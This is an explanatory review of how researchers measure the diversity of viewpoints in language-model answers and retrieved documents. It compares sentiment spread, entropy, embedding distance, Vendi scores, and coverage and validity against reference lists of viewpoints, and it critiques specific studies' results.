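# Measuring the diversity of viewpoints in answers written by language models

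## What it means for an answer to contain diverse views

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about matters on which people disagree, such as whether a hotel is good, what shopkeepers think of a new tax, or whether a city should close streets to cars. The answer can give one opinion, list several, or state how common each one is. Researchers have built a number of metrics to distinguish these kinds of answers. The word "diverse" is used for all of the metrics, although they reward different things.

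*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to choose the reviews that a language model reads before it writes a summary, gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain of noise. A summary could include only the praise, or it could give praise and complaints equal space. It could also reflect their proportions, either by giving three fifths of the space to praise and two fifths to noise or by stating the percentages.

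The summary that is all praise is plainly bad, because it doesn't tell a traveller that two guests in five had a bad time, even though every sentence in it may come from a real review. Such summaries do occur. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. Some strong models, including GPT-5, summarised the disagreement reasonably well. Smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same set-up.

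### Three aims

The choice between the two remaining summaries depends on what a summary is for. It could aim to include every view at least once, to spread its opinions far apart, or to represent each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The following example shows how these aims differ. A satisfied review scores +20 and a noise complaint scores −20 on a scale of feeling, and the measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an opinion from the average.

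| Summary | Views included | Spread | Error in the share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All praise | 1 of 2 | 0 | 40 points |
| Equal length | 2 of 2 | 20 | 10 points |
| In proportion | 2 of 2 | 19.6 | 0 points |

The last two rows have the same count of views. The spread score is slightly higher for the equal-length summary, and the gap grows as opinion becomes more lopsided. If only 10% of guests complained, the proportional summary would have a spread of 12, while the equal-length one would still have a spread of 20 and would overstate the complaints by 40 percentage points.

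Studies that ask people which summary is fairer also have to choose what counts as fair, and the wording of their instructions can partly hide that choice. *Less Is More?* (2025) asked raters to pick the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions was closest to the ratio in the reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) asked them to pick the summary that covered the two sides more equally, meaning that it mentioned the same fraction of each side's distinct opinions. If satisfied guests give three distinct reasons and unhappy guests all name noise, a summary that mentions all four points is equal by that rule, even though three of the four are praise.

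Thakur and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters, using five language models as judges. Each judge compared an answer based on an ordinary search with one based on reviews that another method selected. When the judges saw the true shares and chose the answer whose emphasis fitted them better, a method that matches shares won 34% of its comparisons and a method that selects for variety won 26%. When they chose the answer that covered more distinct viewpoints, the two methods won 38% and 35%. The answers were the same both times, so most of the eight-point lead in the first test came from the definition of fairness.

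### Documents, one answer, many answers

Much of this research concerns retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for those that best match a question, then gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Operators can update the collection without retraining the model, and readers can trace a claim to its source. The search step usually ranks documents by their similarity to the question and keeps a fixed number, often between five and twenty. This ranking doesn't account for differences of opinion, so if the closest matches are mostly positive reviews, the model receives few negative ones.

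A researcher can measure the diversity of the documents a model retrieves or of the answer it writes from them. They can also ask the model the same question many times and measure diversity across the answers, which can differ because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Results for one of these measurements do not apply to the others.

When a model writes an answer from retrieved documents, it can lose opinions that the search found. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (the seller-forum study for short) that a system still fails its user if it retrieves conflicting opinions and then writes them up as a consensus. The study used posts from forums for online sellers, and its successor, *WARP*, used similar posts. In *WARP*, Thakur and colleagues cut the mismatch between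 the opinions in twenty retrieved posts and those in the whole forum by 43%. Yet when a model wrote answers from ten posts chosen in this way, judges preferred them to ordinary answers in only about 55% of the comparisons they could decide, hardly better than chance. Well under half of the retrieved posts discussed what the question asked about, so the model had little relevant material. On hotel reviews, where relevant documents were plentiful, a closely related method won 28 comparisons and lost one.

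Diversity within each answer can increase while diversity across answers decreases. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the raw version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, with the version that its developer had trained to act as an assistant. They asked each version 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, repeating each question five times. The assistant gave far more answers that presented both sides, but its five answers to a question were much more alike, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the raw version.

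Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived why a batch narrows. Developers commonly train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to its rival, the optimum of this training is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

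where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y and π_ref(y) the probability that the original model gave it. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 the formula raises p to the tenth power. With raters split 80 to 20 and an original model that gave both answers equally often, the odds become 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the trained model gives the majority's favourite 99.9999% of the time. That is a result about batches. If the favourite happens to be a balanced answer, almost every user gets a balanced answer, which fits what Lake and colleagues observed.

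The percentages a model states for a group's opinions may not match the answers it gives when asked to respond as a member of that group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two in three openly available models, using questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option the model was most likely to choose. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already called this a knowledge-to-simulation gap. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models stated human distributions more accurately than they reproduced them over repeated answers, but models that did well at one tended to do well at the other.

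### Viewpoint, stance and sentiment

A metric could count viewpoints, stances or sentiments. A viewpoint is a distinct position on a question, usually with its reason, that some people hold, such as "The hotel is poor value, because the bars across the street make sleep impossible." A stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. For example, "The city should make those bars close at midnight" is in favour of early closing. Sentiment is how positive or negative the feeling in a text is, whatever its stance. "It is a disgrace that the city lets those bars stay open until three" is also in favour of early closing, but its sentiment is strongly negative.

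So sentiment is a poor proxy for stance. Stance is also coarser than viewpoint, since two residents may both want the bars to close early, one in order to sleep and the other to keep drunk drivers off the road. A summary with one argument for early closing and one against includes both stances but may leave out most of the viewpoints.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The usual terms for what a model should do about disagreement come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three kinds of pluralism.

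- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name adapts a term from political science, the Overton window, for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
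- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. A test of Overton pluralism checks whether the answer covers all three positions. For steerable pluralism, the tester tells the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility and checks whether the answer does so. A test of distributional pluralism compares the share the model gives each position with the share of residents who hold it. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

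Metrics for the diversity of views are relevant to Overton and distributional pluralism. Steerable pluralism depends on how well a model follows instructions, so a model can be perfectly steerable even if all its unprompted answers are one-sided.

These three aims only loosely fit the three ideals that Sorensen and colleagues describe, though. Including every view is Overton pluralism. Matching shares resembles distributional pluralism, but Sorensen and colleagues define the latter by how often a model gives each answer. A model could satisfy their definition by telling 60% of its users that the hotel is lovely and 40% that it is unbearably loud, and no user would learn that guests disagree. The proportional summary, which reports the shares within one answer, is closer to a remedy for false balance that Sorensen and colleagues suggest in passing, which is to list the reasonable answers with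 the support for each. This leaves open whose support counts and what to do about harmful fringe views. Wide spread matches none of the three ideals, and it is a defect where nearly everyone agrees, because a faithful answer would then have little spread.

### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Diverse views matter because more evidence generally settles questions of fact but does not remove differences of opinion. Agrawal and colleagues contrast "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" with a question about what small business owners think of current tax policy. If θ is the unknown that a question is about and D is the set of available documents, then as D grows, the probability distribution P(θ|D) for the factual question shrinks to a single point, the true rate. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and evidence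 removes it. For the opinion question, the distribution settles on P_pop(θ), the actual spread of opinion among small business owners. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it reflects real variation in the world.

In the hotel example, an estimate that 40% of guests dislike the noise has a standard error of about 15 percentage points if it comes from a random sample of 10 guests. The error falls to about 5 points with 100 guests and to 1.5 with 1,000. The estimate gets more precise but stays near 40%, and no sample size would show that the hotel is simply quiet. Evidence does settle the factual question of what share of guests holds each opinion.

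A system built for facts handles this badly. If its designers reward it for reducing uncertainty about the answer, they also reward it for dropping the 40%. Questions also don't come labeled as asking for facts or opinions. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a search for the shipping rates on small parcels can return both the official price list and sellers' complaints that the rates have gone up, and a search engine that ranks by similarity can't tell them apart.

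Disputed facts are the hard case because they can look like plain facts. The area of a country with a contested border, for example, depends on whose map one accepts. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) defines disputable facts as those that differ depending on the viewpoint, and finds them in the edit histories of controversial Wikipedia articles, where one editor changes a word and another changes it back. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and checked whether four language models acknowledged the dispute. None did so reliably, and letting the models reason at length before answering hurt more than it helped.

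For such questions, including every view seems right, provided that the answer names the authority behind each figure. Matching the share of people who hold each view makes much less sense, because the percentage of people who accept a border does not determine where it runs. An answer can also leave out a common mistake, which is different from a dispute between recognised authorities. If a tenth of the public has the corporate tax rate wrong, the answer does not need to include their figure.

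### Why accuracy and faithfulness scores miss an omitted view

The standard scores for RAG systems did not reveal that the all-praise hotel summary left out complaints about noise. *Ragas* (2023), a widely used set of automatic scores, defines an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the documents, and the score is the fraction that pass. An answer with ten supported statements scores 1, and removing the four about noise leaves the score at 1. Checking whether each statement is true would also miss the omission, because the satisfied guests really were satisfied. Comparing the answer with a reference answer would reveal the omission only if the reference answer mentioned the noise.

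*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two answers from the same model to each of 210 controversial questions. One answer used the five documents that the search ranked highest. For the other, the system aimed to supply two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, and the model was instructed to avoid bias. GPT-5.4 then rated the answers on five-point scales without being told which was which. Coverage of arguments rose from about 4.0 to 4.5 with the balanced version. Support from sources went from 4.81 to 4.79 and accuracy from 4.79 to 4.76, differences too small to distinguish from zero, so these two measures alone would not have shown the improvement in coverage. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs also preferred the balanced version. Because the documents and the instruction changed together, we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused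 the improvement.

The average stance of the answers barely changed either, moving from +0.04 to +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. The average is zero both when every answer is balanced and when half the answers argue only for a position and the other half only against it.

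## How spread of sentiment is measured, and what it misses

Unlike the average, the standard deviation can distinguish a set of balanced answers from one split between two opposed camps. In the seller-forum study, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to measure the spread of sentiment among the documents retrieved by a search, not within the answers that a model then wrote.

### The design of the seller-forum study

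The study compared two searchable collections, or indexes, built from the same texts. The main texts were more than 10,000 documents from six months of discussion among about 8,000 online sellers. The researchers also used 6,256 public reviews of three hotels, in Las Vegas, Bangkok and Honolulu, to see whether the results carried over to another field.

The raw index held the posts as the sellers wrote them. For the enriched index, a language model matched each post against a list of 98 topics, some general and some specific. For each topic in a post, the model recorded the sentiment (positive, negative, neutral or mixed), its intensity (low, medium or high), the effect on the seller's business, any emotions such as frustration or hope, and the type of evidence. It also recorded some facts about the seller, such as the size of the business. The system then stored a separate document for each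 topic, with the labels alongside the text. A post that praised the coupon tool and complained about account suspensions would become two documents, one positive and one negative.

The researchers put 48 questions about four topics to the forum indexes and 57 questions about 15 topics to the hotel indexes. They chose only topics on which people disagreed, using the entropy of sentiment as the test:

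H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that have sentiment i. Entropy is zero when all mentions have the same sentiment and highest when every sentiment is equally common. The cut-off was 0.6. With two sentiments, that corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15 if the logarithm has base 2, and about 71 to 29 if it is the natural logarithm. The paper doesn't specify which. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, this selection may make the gains look larger than they would be on ordinary questions, since no search can find much disagreement on a topic where there is little.

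### The score and the results

The sentiment-intensity score combines two of the labels into one number. Strong, medium and weak positive sentiment score +30, +20 and +10, neutral scores 0, and negative sentiment mirrors the positive side down to −30. For k retrieved documents with scores sᵢ and average s̄, the spread is the standard deviation:

σ = √( (1/k) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² ).

The scale in the seller-forum study has no score for mixed sentiment. In *WARP*, where 4 to 8% of labels were mixed, Thakur and colleagues scored them 0. A guest who loved the breakfast menu but hated the coffee therefore gets the same score for breakfast as a guest who had no feelings about it.

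With 20 documents per question, the average spread was 9.12 for the raw index and 11.56 for the enriched one, a rise of 26.8%. A rise this large across 48 paired questions would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). These figures come from a search that combined similarity of meaning with keyword matching. With similarity alone, the rise was 21.4%.

The gain varied with the type of question:

| What the question asked for | Raw index | Enriched index | Rise |
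|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the business | 8.56 | 11.89 | 38.9% |
| Emotions | 9.56 | 12.82 | 34.1% |
| Processes | 7.82 | 10.44 | 33.5% |
| A detailed overview | 9.14 | 11.80 | 29.1% |
| Specific examples | 9.02 | 11.14 | 23.5% |
| Experiences | 10.64 | 11.30 | 6.2% |

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that questions about experiences gained least because an ordinary search already returns varied personal accounts for them. That fits the raw column, where these questions have the highest spread. But the 48 questions are split over six types, with only about eight per type, so the order of the other rows may be due to chance.

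The enriched index splits posts by topic and adds labels, while the raw index does neither. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a third index that split the posts but left out the labels. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, this third index had a spread of 13.1, compared with 11.56 for the full method. When Mistral Large did it, the spread was 8.11 for the full method, 7.37 for splitting alone and 6.53 for the raw index. Splitting therefore raised the spread in both tests, while adding labels raised it further with Mistral Large but lowered it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who only wants a wider spread of sentiment might do as well by splitting posts without labelling them.

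### More relevant posts also raise the spread

The enriched index returned a larger share of relevant documents than the raw one. The entity match rate, the share of retrieved documents that discuss the thing the question asks about, was 35.4% for the enriched index and 24.8% for the raw one. That is about seven posts in twenty compared with five, so the spread depends heavily on the scores of the other thirteen to fifteen.

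The paper doesn't state that score, but another of its results suggests what it was. The study also measured the spread of business impact, which it scored 10, 20 or 30. The standard deviation of such scores can't exceed 10, or 10.3 with the usual correction for a sample of twenty. Yet the reported standard deviations average 10.55 for the raw index and 12.08 for the enriched one. Some documents must have had a score outside the range, and the natural explanation is that posts that didn't discuss the topic counted as zero.

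If the same holds for sentiment, every off-topic post counts as a neutral opinion and usually pulls the spread down. Replacing some of them with on-topic posts raises the spread even when the on-topic opinions are no more varied than before. Suppose a share m of the documents is on topic, and their scores have average μ and mean square E. The variance of the whole set is then

σ² = mE − m²μ².

If m rises while the on-topic opinions stay the same, σ therefore grows by at most the square root of the factor by which m rises. For 20 documents, √(35.4/24.8) is 1.19, so relevance alone could increase σ by up to 19%. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for the other search depths in the study. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over questions.

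| Documents retrieved | Match rate, raw to enriched | Spread, raw to enriched | Rise in spread | Most that relevance alone could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.7% to 48.5% | 10.10 to 13.51 | 34% | 22% |
| 20 | 24.8% to 35.4% | 9.12 to 11.56 | 27% | 19% |
| 40 | 16.9% to 24.6% | 8.11 to 9.68 | 19% | 21% |
| 60 | 13.3% to 19.0% | 7.28 to 8.52 | 17% | 20% |

Better relevance could explain the whole rise at 40 and 60 documents. It would also explain why the spread shrinks in both indexes as the search goes deeper, since deeper searches return a larger share of off-topic posts.

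In an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues count only the on-topic posts among the top 20, and the spread rises by 16.0%, from 14.29 to 16.57. This is better evidence that the enriched index finds more varied opinions, but the comparison is still slightly uneven, because a standard deviation calculated from five posts tends to be roughly 2 to 6% lower than one from seven posts of the same kind, depending on the formula.

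The hotel results have the same complication. The match rate rose by 38 percentage points for the Las Vegas hotel, and the spread rose by 5.0 points. The increases were 37 and 7.1 points for the Bangkok hotel, and 19 and 3.0 points for the Honolulu hotel. The hotel with the smallest gain in relevance also had the smallest gain in spread. More relevant documents are useful to the person asking, but that is a different benefit from more diverse documents.

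### How reliable the labels are

All of these figures depend on labels from a language model. To test how well people agree about such labels, three annotators went through 129 forum posts. The study reports raw agreement of 80.6%, a Gwet's AC1 of 0.845 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. Both AC1 and kappa correct for chance agreement and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, so it is odd that AC1 looks excellent and kappa looks poor.

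The gap comes from how each one estimates chance. Both have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the study, 91% of the votes were positive. Kappa assumes that annotators who guess would vote positive 91% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in 0.91² + 0.09², or 83.6%, of cases. AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on hard cases and that lopsided votes mean there are few hard cases. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or 16.4%.

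The raw figure of 80.6% is consistent with three annotators choosing between two options and all agreeing on 104 of the 129 posts. On each of the other 25 posts, one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so the share of agreeing pairs is (104 + 25/3)/129, or 87.1%. With that share, the formula gives a kappa of 0.21, which matches the reported 0.23 allowing for rounding, and an AC1 of 0.845.

Agrawal and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa is known to fall when nearly all votes go one way. That is a fair reason, but the low kappa is still informative. About 35 of the 387 votes were negative, and at least 25 of those were on posts where the annotators disagreed, so all three voted negative on at most about three posts. The annotators therefore agreed on a large majority of posts but hardly ever on which ones deserved a negative vote. The paper also doesn't explain what a positive vote meant.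 If there were only two options, the test can't show whether people would agree that a post belongs at +20 rather than +30, which is what the spread depends on.

Spread scores also depend on which model labels the posts, so they are only comparable when they come from the same labeller. The raw index contains no labels, so a search of it should return the same posts whichever model does the labelling, but their spread was 9.12 with Claude's labels and 6.53 with Mistral's. The relative gain from enrichment varied much less, at 24.2% with Mistral, 27.4% with Qwen and 26.8% with Claude.

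Hotel guests give stars with their reviews, so researchers can check a language model's sentiment labels against the stars. Thakur and colleagues did this for 13,533 Yelp reviews, after converting the stars to the seven-step scale. The correlation was 0.91, and the average difference was 7.2 points, which is less than one step. Forum posts have no stars, so researchers can't check their labels this way.

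Errors of one step still affect the spread, because random errors look like disagreement. Suppose that twenty posts should all be labelled +20, but the labeller puts a quarter of them one step too low and a quarter one step too high. The measured spread is then 7.1, although the true spread is 0.

### Why standard deviation favours polarisation

Even with perfect labels, the standard deviation can be higher for a set of documents split between two extremes than for one with a wider variety of opinions. It squares each document's distance from the average, so the documents farthest from the average count most. A set with half its documents at +30 and half at −30 gets the highest possible score, 30. A set spread evenly across all seven steps scores only 20, although it includes mild, moderate and neutral opinions that the first set lacks.

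Entropy, which the study used only to select topics, would rank these two sets in the opposite order. The table gives entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms) and treats each step of the scale as a category.

| Set of documents | Standard deviation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Half at +30, half at −30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Half at +20, half at −20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Equal shares at all seven steps | 20 | 2.8 |
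| Half at +30, half at +20 | 5 | 1.0 |

Entropy has the opposite weakness: it ignores how far apart the categories are. A mix of delighted and pleased customers has the same entropy as a mix of delighted and furious ones in the same proportions. Reporting both measures would help, since the standard deviation doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, and entropy doesn't distinguish the first from the last.

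Neither number depends on which opinions are common in the population. Both would stay the same if every positive post became negative and every negative post became positive. A search that maximises spread can therefore select documents that reflect people's opinions less accurately. Thakur and colleagues tested a method that selects documents for the spread of their sentiment. Its selection matched the opinions on the seller forums slightly worse than an ordinary search did, but it did better on hotel and car reviews.

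### Sentiment is not stance

A set can have a wide spread of sentiment without containing opposing positions. Two sellers might write about a new ban on fake reviews, one thrilled that the site has finally acted and the other furious that it took so long. Their posts could score +30 and −30, the widest spread possible, even though both sellers support the ban. Sentiment spread can also miss real disagreement. If one seller is furious that the fee for small parcels is too high, and another is furious that it is too low to keep out junk, both posts could score −30. The spread would then be zero, although the sellers want opposite things.

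The seller-forum study reduces the problem by labelling each topic separately instead of giving the whole post one score. In one of its sample answers, sellers stuck in loops of automated replies turn to the forum's moderators as a last resort, and several report that only the moderators helped. A post like that can be angry almost throughout and still favour the moderators, so it would be labelled negative as a whole but should be labelled positive on the topic "moderators".

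Separate labels don't remove the problem. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", a happy sentence from an opponent. A label for feelings towards Trump would probably handle that case. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, includes a harder one, a tweet that is negative about Hillary Clinton herself although its author supports her. The survey also includes a tweet that opposes legal abortion without expressing any feeling, which would count as neutral on a sentiment scale.

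People can also reveal a stance by writing about something else. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of a tweet attacking Mitt Romney, written by someone who probably favours Barack Obama. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) tested how well sentiment alone indicates stance, using tweets that people had labelled for both. One test converted the human sentiment labels into stances, with the help of information on whom each tweet was about. When the opinion was about the target of the stance, the F-scores were between 61 and 65, where 100 means no mistakes and no omissions. When the opinion was about someone or something else, the scores fell to between 16 and 29. The sentiment labels came from people, so a better sentiment classifier would not have fixed this.

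A researcher can ask a language model directly for the stance of a text. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o separate prompts for sentiment and for stance on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They found that language models could identify the stance towards one candidate even in tweets that mentioned both. Models trained on hand-scored tweets about the same candidates were the most accurate. Both GPT models are old, and newer ones may need less help.

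For a study like the seller-forum one, the obstacle is more likely to be choosing a target. "Moderators" is a topic, and a seller can want more of them, stricter ones or faster ones. To label stance, someone would first have to write a claim that sellers could be for or against. Hotel reviews are easier to label because they are meant to judge the hotel, and a guest who sounds unhappy is usually against it.

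### Distance between texts

A different approach drops the labels and measures how far apart the texts are in meaning. A model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that defines a direction in space, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For N texts with embeddings xᵢ, the mean pairwise distance is

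MPD = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where the sum covers every pair once.

Comparing embeddings can reveal differences that a sentiment score misses. Complaints about noise and about dirty towels may both score −20, but their embeddings differ. However, Agrawal and colleagues point out that opposing opinions on one topic often have similar embeddings because they share vocabulary. For example, "The moderators always help" and "The moderators never help" differ by one word, but a sentiment score can distinguish them.

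The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate how many different texts a set effectively contains. It puts the cosines of all pairs into an N-by-N table, divides the table by N and takes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1 and so behave like shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Twenty identical texts score 1, and twenty texts whose vectors are all at right angles to one another score 20. If half the texts make one point and the other half make an unrelated one, the score is 2. A 90–10 split lowers it to 1.4.

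Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, used both measures, along with a count of clusters, to find out what makes simulated opinions more diverse. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions taken from real users' chats. In the simplest set-up, each model answered every question 20 times, either as itself or in the role of 20 different people. Another model then split the answers into single opinions. The cluster count groups opinions whose similarity is above about 0.65 and counts the groups. Here are the results for DeepSeek:

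| Measure | No role | Occupation only | Full life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions per question | 328 | 152 | 188 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.702 |
| Clusters, all opinions | 114 | 107 | 139 |
| Clusters, equal samples | 60 | 80 | 96 |
| Vendi score, equal samples | 20.1 | 25.7 | 32.9 |

One sentence naming an occupation increased the mean distance for all seven models, by 0.028 to 0.084. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives increased it by at most 0.015 in the six models Yao tested with this instruction. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly increased it.

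The results in the table also depend heavily on the measure. From no role to a full life story, the mean distance rises by 17%, while the cluster count and the Vendi score for equal samples rise by about 60%. This is partly because the mean distance levels off. Going from seven to fourteen equally common, unrelated opinions raises it only from 0.86 to 0.93, but doubles the Vendi score from 7 to 14. Sample size matters too. When all opinions are counted, giving the model an occupation seems to reduce the number of clusters, but only because the model then produced fewer than half as many opinions. When Yao corrected for this by drawing equal numbers of opinions at random, the occupation increased the number of clusters.

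Sometimes the measures move in opposite directions. When five copies of Kimi, a Chinese model, discussed the questions as a group, giving them life stories increased the mean distance from 0.687 to 0.755 and the Vendi score from 34 to 41, but reduced the number of clusters from 111 to 104. Cluster counts also depend on the similarity threshold. For DeepSeek without a role, the uncorrected count was 61 at a threshold of 0.55 and 183 at 0.75. When Yao split one set of opinions at random into two halves, about 30% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other, so a difference of that size between two methods may be noise.

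It is also unclear whether people perceive the diversity that these methods measure. Yao asked 27 people which of two answers contained the broader range of viewpoints. One answer came from a model given only a person's occupation, and the other from the same model given a more detailed life story. On most models, the life-story answers had a slightly higher mean distance than the occupation answers. The judges chose the life-story answer in 27% of cases and the occupation answer in 44%, though the difference could be chance. Yao had told them not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, but a distance between embeddings can't exclude it. Because the test compared single answers rather than whole sets, the result is only weak evidence against the measure, but it doesn't support the measure either.

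Comparing whole answers with each other can also miss the variety within a single answer, which matters because most users see only one. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) note in *DIVERGE* that the mean distance between answers can underrate an answer that already covers several perspectives. Five thorough answers that all present the same six views are close together and score low, while five one-sided answers can score high. *DIVERGE* therefore adds a second measure, which splits the answers into separate claims and calculates the fraction that don't overlap. This helps reveal variety inside an answer, but the five thorough answers would still lose points for repeating each other.

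A score can also influence design decisions. For *AutoJourn*, a system that drafts news articles from online discussions, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) had GPT-4o write six opinions on each input and measured the distance between the reasons it gave. The version that could consult retrieved documents scored slightly lower, so they used the version without retrieval in their demonstration. But the distance doesn't measure whether the documents support the reasons, and retrieval is often used to provide that support.

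Yao warns that such measures could reward opinions that are off topic or implausible. A test by Thakur and colleagues illustrates the risk. They used a common method that picks documents whose embeddings differ from those of the documents already chosen. Compared with an ordinary search, it cut the share of on-topic documents from 40% to 14% for hotels and from 27% to 11% for cars.

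## Counting the viewpoints an answer covers

Checking an answer against a reference set, a list of viewpoints that people actually hold, can prevent off-topic and implausible opinions from counting as diversity. An irrelevant sentence can increase the distance between texts, but it isn't counted here because it matches no viewpoint on the list.

### Coverage and validity

Let R be the reference set and A the set of viewpoints in the answer. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring two shares together:

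coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

validity = |A ∩ R| / |A|

The bars stand for the number of viewpoints in a set, and A ∩ R contains the viewpoints that are in both the answer and the list. Coverage is the share of the list's viewpoints that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that are on the list.

Suppose a survey on whether a town's bars should close at midnight finds five viewpoints: residents need their sleep, fewer people would drive drunk, bars would lose income, drinkers would move into the streets, and adults can decide for themselves when to go home. A short answer gives the first three, while a long answer gives the first four plus four that nobody in the town holds.

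| Answer | Viewpoints in the answer | Of these, on the list | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Long | 8 | 4 | 80% | 50% |

By coverage alone the long answer wins, although half of it is made up.

Both numbers also depend on how finely the researcher divides opinions. Suppose she splits the point about sleep into two viewpoints, one about workers and one about schoolchildren, and the long answer mentions both. Its coverage becomes 5/6, or 83%, and its validity 5/9, or 56%. If she instead splits the viewpoint that the answer left out, coverage falls to 4/6, or 67%, and validity stays at 50%. The answer hasn't changed in either case, so coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same list of viewpoints.

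The trade-off between coverage and validity also appears in real data. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared texts by five openly available models with texts by people. One task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. A human idea counted as covered if some model's idea was close to it in meaning, and a model's idea counted as valid if it was close to some human idea. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 21% to 50% and reduced validity from 97% to 92%.

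A second group of people, scored in the same way, had 89% coverage and 90% validity. People were slightly less "valid" than the models because some of them had ideas that nobody in the first group had thought of. With opinions, too, an answer may score high on validity only because it includes only the obvious viewpoints, or low because the list is incomplete.

### Deciding when two viewpoints are the same

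To use either formula, a person or program must decide whether two differently worded statements express the same viewpoint. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users sort arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five times in the style of Reddit. The researchers then joined several rewritten passages into one text and asked twelve models how many distinct opinions it contained.

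The best model, QwQ-32B, counted the opinions correctly in 36.2% of the 500 texts. Models often counted too many, apparently because they mistook a rewording of an opinion for a new one. In one case, eight passages expressed only four opinions, and four of the passages made the same point, that schools enforce conformity in ways that harm mental health. All twelve models failed on 47 of the texts. Of their answers for these texts, 71.5% were too high and 24.6% were too low. These proportions may differ for the other texts, which were easier.

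People counted the opinions correctly 44.0% of the time. Their average error was 1.01 opinions, slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's 0.94. The models in this test are small or old, and newer ones may count better. But if people often disagree with how Kialo divides a debate, the number of opinions in a text is partly a matter of convention.

Matching a passage to a given list is much easier. When Nie and colleagues supplied all the opinions on a topic and asked which one a passage came from, the best model was right 85.4% of the time and people 90.6%. Most mistakes were between opinions on the same side, such as "trophy hunting helps conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities". Coverage is therefore easier to measure than validity, which also requires counting all the viewpoints in the answer. Counting too many lowers validity even if the answer contains nothing false or far-fetched.

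A program that links each viewpoint in an answer to the most similar one on the list can also reward repetition, because several rewordings can all count as matches for the same entry. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) addressed this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, which trained small models by rewarding answers that covered more viewpoints. Their program accepted a pair only if each viewpoint was the other's best match and the two were similar enough, then removed both before looking for the next pair. It also masked words from the question, because those words can make unrelated viewpoints look alike.

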